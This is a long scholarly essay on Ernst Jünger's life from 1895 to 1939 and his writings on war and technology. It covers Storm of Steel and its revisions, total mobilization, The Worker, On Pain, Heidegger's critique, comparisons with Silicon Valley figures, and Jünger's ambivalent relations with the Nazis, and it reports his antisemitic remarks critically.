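# Ernst Jünger: his life and his writing on the technical age

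## Soldier, war writer and nationalist journalist, 1895–1929

Ernst Jünger (29 March 1895 – 17 February 1998) was a German army officer, diarist, novelist and essayist who published more than forty books. Many readers outside Germany know only the first, *Storm of Steel* (1920), his account of nearly four years of fighting on the Western Front. He remains controversial in Germany because he praised war and spent much of the 1920s attacking the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after Germany's defeat in 1918.

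Readers turn to Jünger on technology because of the war he fought in. Artillery dominated it, factories supplied the artillery, and men were killed by guns they never saw. Jünger came to believe that machines would soon do to everyone what they had done to soldiers. By technology (*Technik*) he meant machines together with the methods, organisation and habits of mind that accompany them. Schlemmer, in *Das Kleid des Arbeiters*, a master's thesis on this side of his work, finds the same scheme in the early and late writings: technology drives a hidden process that is remaking the world and that needs or produces a new type of human being. Jünger gave the scheme its best-known form around 1930, in his idea of total mobilization. In the 1920s he was much less sure of it, and he sometimes contradicted himself about machines within a single book.

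### Youth and war service

Jünger grew up in and around Hanover, the eldest child of a firmly rationalist chemist. The family followed the latest scientific discoveries and argued about them. He did badly at school, read adventure novels and collected beetles, which he kept doing all his life. He was seventeen when the *Titanic* sank, and in old age he called the disaster a symbol of the shipwreck of the idea of progress. In November 1913 he ran away to join the French Foreign Legion, hoping to hunt big game in Africa. He reached a training camp in Algeria, deserted, and was soon back in the camp. His father had the enlistment annulled within weeks.

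Jünger volunteered for the German army on 1 August 1914. In a 1925 essay that Bosincu (2021) quotes in *Ernst Jünger’s Ethopoietic Authorship*, he recalled that his generation had gladly left its offices, lecture halls and factories, because men in the big cities had come to feel like small wheels in a tangled mechanism. They went to war partly to get away from machines, but the war itself was heavily mechanized.

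Jünger reached the front in Champagne at the end of December 1914 with a Hanoverian fusilier regiment. He became a lieutenant in late 1915 and fought on the Somme in 1916, at Cambrai in 1917 and in the German spring offensive of 1918. He made his name leading assault troops (*Stoßtrupps*), small parties that broke into enemy trenches ahead of the main infantry. He owed much of his survival to luck. On the Somme, he was in hospital with a shrapnel wound when his platoon returned to the line and a British attack wiped it out. In March 1918 a single shell hit his company while it was bunched together, and he lost about half of it. In *Fire and Blood* (1925) he wrote that he ran in blind terror, crawled into a hole, and went back to the wounded only when his sense of responsibility overcame his fear. Schlemmer counts this among the few signs of shock Jünger ever gave.

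On 25 August 1918 a bullet went through Jünger's lung and ended his part in the war. By his own count he had been hit fourteen times. A month later, in a Hanover hospital, he learned that he had won the Pour le Mérite, the highest Prussian decoration for bravery, rarely given to lieutenants.

### *Storm of Steel* and its versions

All this time he had kept a diary, which filled fourteen notebooks. Kiesel (2014), who edited the critical edition of *Storm of Steel*, writes in *Kriegswerkzeug* that he knows of no other front diary that covers so long a period so densely. At his father's suggestion, Jünger turned the diary into that book and privately printed two thousand copies in 1920, with the family gardener standing in as publisher. The Berlin publisher Mittler brought out a second edition in March 1922. Jünger went back to the notebooks for the third edition. In a preface that *Vorvort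 zur 2. Auflage* (2010) reproduces in part, he remarked how odd it was to sit in a comfortable armchair deciphering their scrawl.

The 1920 text stays close to the diary and has almost no politics in it, but Jünger was already altering the record. Kiesel compares the two accounts of Jünger's last attack, which everyone present knew was hopeless. In the diary, the battalion commander tells his officers that he has a "sad" announcement to make: they are to attack. In the book, Jünger changes "sad" to "grave", which makes the commander sound heroic rather than tired.

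Jünger revised the book six times between 1920 and 1978. The 1924 version mattered most at the time because it reached a wide public. In it he gave the war a political meaning that he had not found while fighting it. He wrote that the nation had revealed itself to him in the lost war, and that men had not died for it in vain. He cut these passages from the 1934 version, and Kiesel thinks he did so to make the book harder for the Nazis to use as propaganda. The word "grief" first appears in the sixth version, of 1961, in a passage about an English officer whom Jünger had killed. He wrote there that the state can relieve a soldier of responsibility but not of grief, which reaches deep into his dreams. In *Copse 125* (1925) he had looked at the same ruined country and recommended banishing grief, arguing that fields get ploughed again and people have more children than anyone needs.

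DW, the German broadcaster, interprets the repeated rewriting as a traumatised man's attempt to give meaning to horror. That fits the 1961 passage well but the other two changes less well, since Jünger added the nationalism when he became a nationalist writer and removed it after the Nazis, whom he disliked, had taken over the nationalist cause.

The revisions also make the final text an unreliable guide to what Jünger thought about technology in 1920. Schlemmer compared it with the 1922 edition and found that the images most often quoted are late additions. The 1922 edition does not call tanks "war elephants of the technical battle" or repair crews "workers in the deadly space". It does compare a low-flying aircraft to a carrion bird and describe soldiers with hard, immobile faces, but most of its images come from natural disasters. Shellfire is a hurricane or a firestorm, and a man is as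 powerless against it as against an eruption. Jünger does not ask what caused the war or what it was for.

Readers drew opposite lessons from the book. A Swiss military journal recommended it in the early 1920s for training officers, and German nationalists celebrated it. But Erich Maria Remarque, who wrote *All Quiet on the Western Front*, said in 1929 that Jünger's books had a stronger pacifist effect than almost any others, and Paul Levi, a former chairman of the German Communist Party, thought hardly anyone had written a more terrible indictment of war. Kiesel attributes part of the book's force to its use of the first person. Most famous war books of the time are novels about a squad, which spread the killing over invented characters, while Jünger writes about what he did himself. He tells how he was strolling along his trench one morning when he saw an Englishman walking in the open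 far behind the enemy's lines. Though nobody was threatening him, he snatched a rifle from the nearest sentry, set the sights at six hundred and shot the man, whose brown sleeve he could see in a shell hole long afterwards. He describes the shooting directly and doesn't excuse it, so readers have to judge him for themselves.

### Master or servant

The 1920 preface already contains the problem that occupied Jünger for the rest of the decade. He wrote there that matter had shown its overwhelming importance in the war, and that commanders had come to value even men as material. Miller points out in *Die Maschine im Frühwerk Ernst Jüngers* that this has little to do with a love of gadgets. *Storm of Steel* mentions tanks perhaps half a dozen times. When four come over a rise, the artillery flattens them within minutes, and one folds in half like a tin toy. Inspecting the wrecks later, Jünger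 thinks about how miserable the crews must have been inside.

In 1921 he published an article on technology in the battle of the future in the *Militär-Wochenblatt*, an army journal. He argued from economic history that the craftsman cannot compete with the machine and must go over to it or perish, and that the soldier must now adapt to it in the same way. Armies, he wrote, would need men with technical understanding, and the old storming courage would have to become clearer and colder.

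*War as Inner Experience* (*Der Kampf als inneres Erlebnis*, 1922) takes nearly the opposite view. Its opening chapters, which appear in their 1926 revision in *Betrachtungen zur Zeit* (2015), a volume of Jünger's collected works, describe a pre-war Europe drunk on material things, where the machine looked like the key to becoming godlike. Jünger says that beneath their refinement people remained as naked and raw as the inhabitants of forest and steppe, and that the war proved it. Everything the brain had devised over the centuries now served only to multiply the force of the fist. He called what broke out the elemental, meaning the forces of danger, pain and struggle that he thought bourgeois society had tried to shut out. He thought weapons mattered little by comparison, because the last rush at an enemy releases the same feelings whether a man swings a carved club or a hand grenade. In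 his view, no technical terror can match the second in which another human face appears in front of a soldier, because a human enemy has the will to kill and a projectile has no will.

This vivid argument rests on an exception. Bousquet (2016), in *Ernst Jünger and the Problem of Nihilism*, observes that such meetings were rare in a war of long-range weapons, and that Jünger's own diaries are full of accidents that decided who lived, regardless of his courage or skill. Jünger knew this, and in the same book he calls men "a kind of charcoal" thrown under the cauldron of war to keep the work going. He describes a battle of machines as a lifeless mechanism so vast that man almost disappears before it, but then he takes this back and says that man is behind it all: "Only he gives the machines their direction and meaning."

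Jünger never settled on one view of the machine. In *Fire and Blood* he writes of "the domination of the machine over man, of the servant over the master". In an essay of December 1925 called "The Machine" he complains that people had meant it to work for them as an iron servant but had got caught in its gears, and that every new machine is a new burden. Miller compares these with other statements from about the same time, in which the machine is a plain tool, an expression of a people's culture, or an independent power that created the battle of matériel on its own. Jünger never defined the word, so he didn't have to choose between these views. In *Copse 125* and *Fire and Blood* his imagery begins to merge men and machines, with the machines becoming livelier and the men stiffer. Naval guns become mammoths and an aircraft a dainty butterfly, while the soldiers' faces come to look like skulls.

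In these war writings he also tried to make the merger of man and machine attractive. His generation, he wrote, was the first to reconcile itself with the machine and to see beauty in it as well as use. "Yes, the machine is beautiful", he wrote, at least to anyone who loves life in all its power, and it ought to give people some deeper satisfaction than the supply of their basic needs. He thought men could achieve this by transferring their own will and coldness onto it, until nerves and steel worked as one. Jünger describes the union he wanted but does little to show that the man in it would still direct the machine.

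In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt, with *Storm of Steel* in mind, wrote that the worshippers of war had been the first to admit that war in the age of machines could not breed chivalry, courage or honour. It gave men bare destruction and the humiliation of being "small cogs in the majestic wheel of slaughter". So far as Jünger answers this difficulty in the war books, he does so by judging a soldier by whether he can endure and affirm the experience, rather than by his deeds. He wrote that a man who found only suffering in the war had lived through it "as a slave". He also thought the cause did not matter: "Essential is not what we are fighting for, but how we fight." He called dying with conviction for a plain error the greatest thing there is.

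This view preserves the soldier's dignity in mechanized war, but if the cause does not matter, he has no grounds for refusing to fight for a bad one.

### What he took from Nietzsche

The idea that one should affirm the worst comes from Friedrich Nietzsche. Jünger said in *Copse 125* that his generation owed Nietzsche almost everything that had moved it most. Nietzsche called nihilism the condition in which the highest values have lost their force and nothing has yet replaced them. He distinguished two forms. In passive nihilism, people are too exhausted to believe in anything or want anything. Active nihilism comes from strength, when the spirit has outgrown its old values and destroys them, making room for new ones. Nietzsche therefore saw nihilism as a transitional stage, to be overcome by carrying it through to its end.

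Nietzsche wrote little about machines, and most of it was hostile. Bousquet collects the passages. In one, Nietzsche writes that mankind uses up individuals as fuel to heat its great machines, and asks what the machines are then for. Jünger's image of charcoal probably comes from this passage. In another, Nietzsche calls the machine a teacher because it trains masses of men to work together, each doing only one thing, and so provides the model for political parties and war. In a late fragment he imagines the whole earth under a single economic administration, with human beings as ever smaller cogs. He thought this would provoke a counter-movement, a higher kind of man who would stand on the mechanised mass and give it meaning. On this view, complete mechanisation is necessary for getting beyond it.

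This background helps explain Jünger's hopes for the machine. If the war of matériel was finishing off values that were already hollow, a strong man could welcome it. Bousquet finds a small example of this destruction in *Storm of Steel*, where German engineers blow up church towers because enemy gunners use them to take bearings. He grants that the war books never discuss nihilism by name, so the link is his reconstruction, but their vocabulary of will, power and affirmation supports it.

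Jünger seems to have felt a difficulty with the doctrine, which is that people amid the ruins cannot easily tell destruction that clears the ground from destruction that merely destroys. His novella *Sturm* (1923) is about an officer, Sturm, who cannot tell the difference. He accepts that the war is necessary but sees no sense in the likelihood that it will crush him like an ant. He reads his comrades a story in which mechanisation has swept over Europe like a plague and left a desert, and he later dies in action. The critic Hans-Harald Müller reads the novella as Jünger's admission that his attempts to portray the war had failed. Schlemmer instead blames the character, who keeps looking for meaning with his intellect when Jünger believed that only instinct could reach it. Müller's reading is simpler, since Sturm himself tries to write about the fighting and fails.

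Nearly sixty years later, in 1982, Jünger conceded the main point to *Der Spiegel*. During the First World War, he said, he had still believed that "man was stronger than the material". Since then it had become clear that "the technicians have won and destroyed the old orders", and heroism no longer had anything to do with being a soldier. He did not say when he had changed his mind, but much of his writing from the 1920s suggests that he already suspected this.

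### The journalism and the state he wanted

Jünger left the army in 1923, studied natural sciences at Leipzig and Naples, and left university in 1926 without a degree. By then he was a political writer, and he wrote more than 130 articles for nationalist papers, many of them in *Die Standarte*, which belonged to the Stahlhelm, the big league of front-line veterans. He helped to edit *Arminius*, which tried to unite the quarrelling nationalist groups, and contributed to *Widerstand*, where Ernst Niekisch was trying to combine German nationalism with Bolshevism. He saw this work as a form of fighting. *Writing as a »Continuation of War by Other Means«* (Ackermann, 2017) starts from a letter of December 1928 in which Jünger told his brother Friedrich Georg that they must learn to treat literary work as a means of war. In an interview the next year, Jünger described his books as part of Germany's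 "moral and intellectual armament for the next war".

Jünger wanted a new state based on "the national, the social, the martial and the dictatorial idea", and otherwise thought its constitutional form a side issue. This state of front-line soldiers, as he called it, would abolish the bourgeois order and, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, prepare for another world war. He wanted to school a revolutionary elite and had little interest in winning over the masses. He demanded that nationalists boycott every election. He wished the Nazi Party well from a distance, but objected to its seeking power through parliament.

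Jünger thought the Nazis' biological theory of race was hair-splitting. He saw blood as something metaphysical, an instinctive tie to the sources of life, and did not consider antisemitism an essential question. Yet he repeated antisemitic stock phrases about the destructive qualities of the Jews. In a 1930 article on nationalism and the "Jewish question", he attacked the assimilated Jew as an ally of liberalism and wrote that he could either be a Jew in Germany or not be at all. Schlemmer records Jünger's respect for Orthodox Judaism and his later horror at the persecution, but still calls these statements disastrous.

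Scholars often classify the Jünger of these years as part of the "Conservative Revolution", a later label for Weimar writers who rejected both liberal democracy and a return to monarchy. Bousquet calls him a major figure of the movement. Schlemmer is more careful, noting that Jünger's circle spoke of a "new nationalism", a vague term that is hard to distinguish from "Conservative Revolution". Ackermann rejects any such classification. He argues that Jünger took his language from the battlefield to stay outside politics, and that nobody can say what his politics were.

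Jünger told his readers a good deal about his politics when he called for a dictatorship, a ban on voting and a new war, even if he never explained how the dictatorship would govern. "Conservative" is the doubtful half of the label, because he did not much care what survived from the old Germany. The French historian Louis Dupeux has argued that he used even the nation as an explosive and never treated it as an absolute. The American historian Jeffrey Herf coined a different term, "reactionary modernism", for the wish to reject liberal democracy while pushing technology forward as hard as possible for the sake of German power. Bosincu applies this term to Jünger, and it has the advantage of taking technology into account.

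## Total mobilization and The Worker, 1930–1934

In 1930 Jünger edited *War and Warrior* (*Krieg und Krieger*), a collection of essays by nationalist writers that included his own short essay "Total Mobilization". In his war books he had never settled whether men controlled their machines or served them. In the essay he turned from that question to what the war had done to people who never went near the front.

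### The woman at her sewing machine

Jünger begins the essay by comparing wars to volcanoes, which throw up the same lava in very different landscapes. He thought that war always came from the same source, and he wanted to describe the landscape in which it had broken out in 1914.

Jünger used the term partial mobilization for the way kings had gone to war with only part of what their countries possessed, as Heredero Campo (2023) explains in *Técnica, cuerpo y dualismo*. The monarch relied on an army tied to the crown, and a natural instinct kept him from spending more than his own estates were worth. Total mobilization draws every activity and resource of a society into one process of work that can serve war. Armies of transport, food supply and arms manufacture grow up beside the armies in the field. In a passage that Bousquet quotes, Jünger writes that eventually every movement, "be it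 that of the homeworker at her sewing machine", has at least an indirect use for the battlefield.

The seamstress is a good example because she is so far from being a soldier: she works at home and nobody has called her up. If she sews army tunics, her connection to the war is obvious. Even if she sews children's coats, she frees a factory to make tunics, and her cloth and thread arrive on the railways that carry the shells.

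Conscription takes men of a certain age away from their jobs for a fixed time and makes them soldiers, whereas total mobilization leaves people in their jobs and changes what their work is for. A planned war economy is closer to total mobilization, but a ministry runs it and can shut it down when peace comes. Jünger thought total mobilization carried itself out more than anyone carried it out. It needed only what he called a readiness for mobilization, and the armistice did not end it. In *The Worker* (1932), the book in which he developed the idea, he wrote that mobilization was still burning under the cover of peace. He also denied that rest or leisure was the opposite of work, writing that the workplace has no limits and the working day lasts twenty-four hours (2017 English translation).

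Despite his contempt for democracy, Jünger concluded that the United States had been the great mobilizer of the war. Heredero Campo notes that he cited Goethe's poem congratulating America on having no ruined castles. The country had few old ranks and loyalties to clear away before it could mobilize. Jünger also thought that faith in progress, "the great popular church" of the nineteenth century, had prepared people for mobilization by leading them to believe that more technology was always good.

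The phrase "at least indirect" makes the idea hard to test. Almost any work is of some indirect use to an army, in 1926 as much as in 1916, so it is hard to use the concept to distinguish a country at war from an industrial country at peace. Jünger would have accepted this, since he thought the difference was disappearing, but then it is unclear what evidence could have shown him that he was wrong.

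The Marxist critic Walter Benjamin reviewed *War and Warrior* in 1930 under the title "Theories of German Fascism". Berry quotes the review at length in *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre* (March 2026) and highlights its main charge, that Jünger's circle had made a mystical cult of war. Benjamin wrote that they had applied art for art's sake to war. He objected that they kept talking about heroism, although gas would leave soldiers nothing to be heroic about and would abolish the distinction between soldier and civilian.

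Jünger agreed about the civilians, and a woman sewing at home is hardly heroic, so the charge fits his war books better than this essay. Benjamin's stronger objection was to the claim that mobilization carries itself out. In his account, capitalist society had built up enormous technical power but kept technology from shaping how people lived together. The surplus power went into war because society had not been ready "to make technology its own organ". People could change this arrangement, and technology could then become "a key to happiness". Jünger gave no reason for ruling this out. After 1918, governments dismantled much of their wartime control of food and labour, which they could hardly have done if nobody had been in charge of it.

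### The argument of *The Worker*

*The Worker* appeared in autumn 1932, a few months before Hitler took power. Jünger wrote in the preface that he was offering a sharp description of a new reality, not a new system. He compared his method to military drill, in which soldiers practise the same movement on one object after another. The book is repetitive as a result, and Jünger asserts much more than he proves, but it does contain an argument.

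Jünger writes that anyone who comes within technology's reach must accept its means and speak their language, or perish. Whoever accepts becomes the object of technical processes as well as their subject. A man who has electricity installed gains comfort but loses some of the independence he had with his lamp. A farming country that orders machines also has to order engineers, and so pays a kind of tribute to its suppliers. In Jünger's view, a power that adopts technology can reach only the results already contained in it, as a sum contains its answer. A church or a king therefore cannot treat technology as a neutral store of useful devices and take only what it likes. For this reason he had some respect for the losers. The Church that fought the new astronomy, the knight who despised guns and the weaver who smashed machines had all sensed what they would give up by accepting technology.

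The farm is a good test of this, because German conservatives liked to think of the peasant as timeless. Farmers around 1930 were fighting desperately over tariffs and prices. Jünger sympathised but thought they had already lost. He wrote that a field worked with machines and fed with factory-made nitrogen is no longer the same field. Elsewhere in the book he pointed out that nitrogen compounds also go into explosives, which puts the farmer in much the same position as the woman at her sewing machine. He wanted the state to help farmers reorganise cultivation and settlement according to a plan, and he dismissed the idea of preserving them in a sort of nature reserve.

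Much of this is right. A farmer who buys nitrogen depends on the factory and the railway, and he can't easily stop buying it while his neighbours' yields go up. But Jünger also says that only the Worker's way of life remains open to the farmer, and that the farmer's freedom consists in recognising this. Soviet collectives, Danish cooperatives and Bavarian family farms have all used tractors and artificial fertiliser, yet they differed greatly in how much they let farmers decide for themselves. The machines narrowed farmers' choices but didn't determine who owned the land or who gave the orders.

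Jünger next argues that technology destroys the old values simply by being used. His evidence is again the war, which he now sees as a struggle between two ages. He says that nearly all the monarchies fell, on the winning side as well as the losing one, which overlooks Britain, Italy and Belgium. He calls technology the most determined anti-Christian power so far, although the people who use it need not be atheists. A gunner who takes his bearings from a Gothic cathedral, for example, may have nothing against God. Jünger thinks churches that try to speak the language of technology only hasten their own decline, and he claims to find deeper piety among the spectators at a cinema or a motor race than in front of an altar.

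Jünger did not regret this destruction, because he believed it was preparing a new order. He called anarchy "the first, necessary stage" on the way to new hierarchies, which would meet less resistance as the old ties loosened. He expected that technology would then stop developing. He saw the ugly, half-finished cities of 1932 as workshops, where nothing was meant to last. He had noticed that in museums such as the Deutsches Museum in Munich the early models of a machine are the complicated ones, and he concluded that tools were becoming simpler and approaching perfection. Once they reached it, buildings and customs could become permanent again. His prediction about technology is one of the few in the book that can be checked, and more than ninety years later technology is still developing, with no sign of stopping.

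Bousquet finds it perverse to suppose that hollowing out old values will lead to the founding of new ones, by a mechanism that Jünger left "as unspecified as numinous". The objection is strong, since the fall of a king does not establish who or what should replace him. Jünger's answer, so far as he has one, is that the damage all runs in the same direction, which reveals that it comes from a hidden centre. But states and firms competing for power and profit would produce much the same pattern without a hidden centre, and Jünger mentions economic competition only to call it a mask.

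### The Worker and his tools

The hidden centre is the *Gestalt* of the Worker. Jünger used the word Gestalt to mean a form that stamps a whole age and gives its people, tools and institutions a common character. Heredero Campo compares the Gestalt to a seal that leaves its imprint on the people of the age, who become types rather than individuals. He thinks the idea is close to Neoplatonism, in which the visible world derives from a higher and unchanging source. Bousquet, who draws on the philosopher Vincent Blok, places it nearer to Nietzsche's formations of rule, which are structures of power that last for a while in a world of constant change. Jünger's text supports both readings, since he describes the Gestalt as an unmoving centre but also describes a new power pushing out an old one.

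Jünger now argued that technology is the way in which the Gestalt of the Worker mobilizes the world, with both men and machines as its instruments. This let him avoid the question of whether man is the master or the servant of technology. In his view, those who call man its creator and those who call him its victim make the same mistake, because they connect man and technology directly.

The Worker is therefore not a member of a social class, and an engineer or a general could represent the Worker as well as a miner could. Bousquet notes that Jünger dismissed the proletarian of socialist theory as a product of bourgeois thinking, since socialists wanted economic freedom or economic power while the Worker wanted power in general. The Worker's opposite is the bourgeois, who puts security among the highest values. Jünger often called the Workers a "race", but he said that race in this sense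 had nothing to do with biology and that the Gestalt mobilized all human beings without distinction. He thought that some non-Western peoples might represent it better than Europeans.

In the new order, people and machines would form what Jünger called organic constructions. These unions would be so close that people would use their tools with the naive confidence with which an animal uses its organs (quoted in Assheuer, 2025, *Faschismus als Endsieg der Evolution?*). Jünger had wanted something like this since the war books. He now said that the more people represented the Worker, the more technology would help rather than destroy them. But his argument is circular, because he gives hardly any way of recognising such people except that they master technology.

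### The body as an outpost

In *On Pain* (1934) Jünger thought he had found a better test in how people deal with pain. In the liberal world, he wrote, the body is the highest value, so people try to keep pain away from it. Monks and soldiers treat the body as an object, like an outpost that a commander can hold or sacrifice, and they organise their lives so that pain never catches them unprepared. Jünger saw this attitude spreading. He called it a "second" and colder consciousness, the ability to see oneself from outside, and found it in photography and in sport, where the stopwatch had come to matter more than the opponent.

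Jünger's examples of organic construction are harsh. In Berlin he had watched an armoured police car drive straight through a furious crowd, which could only boo. The most extreme example came from a newspaper story about a torpedo that the Japanese navy was said to be developing. A man locked in a tiny compartment would steer it to the target, serving as both a technical component of the weapon and its real intelligence. Jünger thought one could build aircraft on the same principle and dive them into the enemy's nerve centres. Japan used both kinds of weapon ten years later.

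Jünger called the idea of a manned torpedo dreadful, but he also called the superiority of the man inside it the highest there is. The example shows the essay's flaw, which is that it treats self-command and obedience as the same thing. A fasting monk commands his own body, whereas the man in the torpedo may have mastered his fear, but an admiral has decided what his body is for. Jünger says openly that the weapon requires "resolute men obedient to authority". The union of man and machine was supposed to end man's servitude, but in the torpedo, its most complete form, the man dies on someone else's orders.

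By this time Jünger was less confident about the new order. He wrote that the age was in a last and remarkable phase of nihilism, in which new social orders had spread widely but matching values were "yet to be seen". He also wondered whether the second consciousness would ever acquire values that could justify what he called the growing petrification of life. This nearly concedes the objection Bousquet later made.

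### Heidegger's reading

The philosopher Martin Heidegger took *The Worker* more seriously than almost anyone else. According to Bousquet, he devoted a whole semester to it at the University of Freiburg in 1939–40 and later acknowledged that it had greatly influenced his own thinking about technology. He valued it for its description of technology, which Jünger saw as more than a collection of tools. It had become the basic way modern reality was organised as will to power, Nietzsche's term for the drive of all life to expand and dominate.

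Heidegger did not think that Jünger had understood what he was describing. In a text from the time of the course, he called Jünger a describer who submitted to an answer Nietzsche had already given, and compared him to a miner working furiously in a mine that Nietzsche had blown open. Jünger expected the will to power to lead beyond nihilism. Heidegger came to see it as no way out, because it was the culmination of the Western philosophy that had led to nihilism. He put this point to Jünger in their exchange of the 1950s. He also thought that the Gestalt brought back the Platonism Nietzsche had tried to overturn, since, like Plato's Ideas, it was a fixed form behind a changing world.

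Heidegger's objection is more fundamental than Bousquet's, because even a good explanation of how new values arise would not satisfy him if those values were products of the will to power. But unlike Bousquet's, it will persuade only readers who accept Heidegger's account of Western philosophy.

### Silicon Valley and the case for diagnosis

In the German monthly *Blätter* in December 2025, Assheuer calls Jünger's futurism, "with some exaggeration", the missing link between the European right and the technology investors around Donald Trump. He compares *The Worker* with the views of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. He argues that all of them want to speed up technology, think little of democracy, and present technical change as a force of nature that nobody has the right to refuse. He also compares Jünger's organic construction with Musk's company Neuralink, which is trying to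 connect brains to computers.

There is little evidence that Musk, Andreessen or Thiel has read Jünger. Assheuer says, without giving a reference, that Musk recommends *Storm of Steel*, and adds that *The Worker* would suit him better. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto draws on the Italian Futurist Marinetti and names as an enemy Nietzsche's "Last Man", who lives comfortably and takes no risks. Jünger attacked the same figure, but both men could have taken it from Nietzsche. Assheuer points out that Thiel and Jünger both scorn the promise of "peace and security". But the phrase comes from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and Thiel uses it when he talks about the Antichrist, so he need not have found it in Jünger. The only clear case of influence in Assheuer's article is the German playwright Botho Strauß, who admired Jünger and wrote in 1992 that technology was becoming ever more organic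 and would finally merge with nature.

The resemblance is partly real, since Jünger wrote that one should increase the force and speed of the processes in which people were caught up. But Assheuer himself says the American libertarians want to shrink the state, and Andreessen believes in competition and growth. Jünger wanted a state that planned all work, and he ridiculed the idea of endless progress.

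Berry's essay applies Benjamin's review to artificial intelligence, without claiming that anyone in the industry has read Jünger. He thinks that talk of machine "intelligence" hides the labour and energy behind the systems, much as talk of heroism once hid the reality of the trenches. His dismissal of these systems as statistical pattern recognition is weaker than his argument that ethics boards and regulators discuss how to introduce a technology when people should also be able to refuse it. He cites Utah, which in January 2026 allowed an AI system called Doctronic to renew prescriptions without a doctor. He says officials there are evaluating how well it works and never ask whether it should exist. But the system needed the state's permission, so Utah could have refused it, which counts against Jünger's claim that people must speak the language of technology or perish.

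Other readers defend *The Worker* as a diagnosis. Costea (a co-translator of the book) and Amiridis argue in *Ernst Jünger, total mobilisation and the work of war* that Jünger saw how people under total organisation come to think of destruction as a kind of production. Russell Berman, in his preface to the English edition of *On Pain*, compares Jünger with the left-wing philosopher Theodor Adorno. Both described people turning themselves into objects, which Jünger welcomed and Adorno saw as damage. Berman thinks the description still applies to parts of democratic life, and one of Jünger's examples supports him. Jünger observed that people argue endlessly about executing murderers, but hardly anyone disputes the yearly toll of traffic deaths.

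Jünger is not a neutral observer in *The Worker*. He writes that every new conflict anywhere in the world will strengthen "our position", and he sides with those determined to continue the war by all means. In a 1963 preface, he still said he had been looking for a standpoint from which people could welcome events as well as understand them.

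## The Nazi regime, occupied Paris and the war diaries, 1933–1949

When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis had good reason to expect Jünger's help. He shared their hatred of the republic and had been on fairly friendly terms with their party. In the 1920s he and Hitler had exchanged books, a signed *Fire and Blood* for a copy of *Mein Kampf*. He had written articles suggesting that nationalists and Nazis could build a new Germany together. Stuttaford writes in *The importance of being Ernst* that he had even contributed briefly to the party's own publications. Yet he refused nearly everything the Nazis offered him, though his motives varied.

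### Offers and refusals

Neaman's *Ernst Jünger and Storms of Steel* records that Hitler offered Jünger a seat in the Reichstag, the German parliament, in 1927. Jünger turned it down, which took no great courage. He was telling nationalists to boycott elections altogether, so his refusal need not have meant that he disliked the Nazis. He objected to the party in those years partly because he found it too tame. In 1930 he attacked Hitler for opposing the Rural People's Movement, a revolt of indebted farmers in northern Germany, some of whom had planted bombs.

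The Nazis criticized Jünger too. Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, was disappointed by *The Adventurous Heart* (1929), a book of dreamlike sketches, and dismissed Jünger as "just ink, literature!" In October 1932 the party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, attacked him for rejecting its doctrine of blood and soil. One of its writers, Thilo von Trotha, objected that *The Worker* had no racial biology and put the planet before the nation, and warned that Jünger was "entering the zone of the head shot".

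Early in 1933 the Gestapo, the new secret police, searched Jünger's Berlin flat, and he began burning his letters and papers from the previous decade. Refusing the regime's offers was riskier from then on, but he turned down a second offer of a Reichstag seat and, in November, membership of the Prussian Academy of the Arts, which the Nazis now controlled. By some accounts he also declined to head the Reich Chamber of Literature, which every professional writer had to join. He refused to speak on Goebbels's radio, and his name never appeared on the declarations of loyalty that other writers signed. He left Berlin for the provinces, where he went on publishing but kept out of the regime's public life.

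The regime could still use the books he had already written. According to the publisher's note to the Standard Ebooks edition of Jünger's *The Storm of Steel*, the book was a favourite of Nazi propagandists in the early 1930s because of its nationalism, which he cut in 1934. After the Nazis printed extracts from it without asking him, he forbade them to use his work again. On 14 June 1934 he wrote to the *Völkischer Beobachter* asking it to print nothing of his. It was a dangerous time to offend the party, as two weeks later Hitler had dozens of political opponents and rivals murdered.

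He and his brother Friedrich Georg also resigned from their old regiment's veterans' association when it expelled its Jewish members. He was not avoiding an office this time, and by leaving he gave up the company of men he had fought beside. His resignation is hard to reconcile with his 1930 article on the "Jewish question", in which, as Neaman notes, he called Germans and Jews as separate as "oil and water". He seems to have held a hostile theory about Jews in general while feeling bound by military honour to the Jewish soldiers he knew.

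### *On the Marble Cliffs*

Jünger published his short novel *On the Marble Cliffs* in 1939, shortly after the war began. The narrator and his brother have given up soldiering to study plants in a house above a peaceful bay. In the forests to the north lives the Chief Forester, a tyrant whose followers spread fear among the farmers and herdsmen. While looking for a rare flower, the brothers come upon Köppelsbleek, a clearing hung with skulls and flayed skins, where the Forester's men torture their victims. One evening two noblemen who plan to strike at the Forester, Braquemart and the young Prince of Sunmyra, arrive in a powerful car that hums like an insect. Their attempt fails and both men die. The Forester then burns and conquers the whole region, and the brothers flee abroad.

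Many readers took the Forester for Hitler or for Hermann Göring, who held the title of Reich Forest Master, and Köppelsbleek for a concentration camp. After 1944 some thought the Prince of Sunmyra stood for the officers who had tried to kill Hitler. Jünger resisted these readings. He called the book a shoe that fitted various feet and said the Forester could equally well have been Stalin. The censors let the novel appear, and the Gestapo did not move against it until 1942.

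The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Neo-Burgundian technocracy*, finds the Hitler reading "both simplistic and implausible". He points out that the story is set in an invented age, both medieval and futuristic, where knights with their own livery drive fast cars. Part of that reading also fails on dates, because Jünger wrote the book five years before the July plot and could not have been portraying the plotters. The Forester is an odd likeness of Hitler too, since he rules through vagabonds and hounds and has no mass party, ministries or factories. Even so, a German who read about a torture camp in 1939 did not need an exact likeness to think of his own government. *The aesthetics of Ernst Jünger*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, argues that the novel is obviously critical of Hitler, though it seems impossible to say precisely how.

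Braquemart is the novel's most important character for understanding Jünger's thinking about technology. Tooze quotes the critic William Rey, who pointed out in 1952 that Braquemart is the Forester's modern rival for power, not a defender of the old order. He is a cold theorist who divides mankind into masters and slaves. The Forester would turn the bay over to wild beasts, while Braquemart would settle it with slaves and their armies. Seven years earlier, in *The Worker*, a man so at home with machines and so free of old scruples might have been a founder of the new order. In 1939 Jünger makes him a nihilist who knows how to take power but doesn't know what to use it for. Braquemart fails even to take it, and the narrator instead admires the weary young prince beside him.

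Jünger had therefore stopped believing that destruction prepares the way for something better. But in the novel, terror and technical skill belong to two separate enemies, while in Germany one government had both. He later came closer to describing that government when he said that the Nazis had offered only "the purely technical execution of total mobilization", a remark that Bousquet quotes. He was condemning the Nazis, but he left open the possibility that someone else might have mobilized a society properly.

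### A staff officer in Paris

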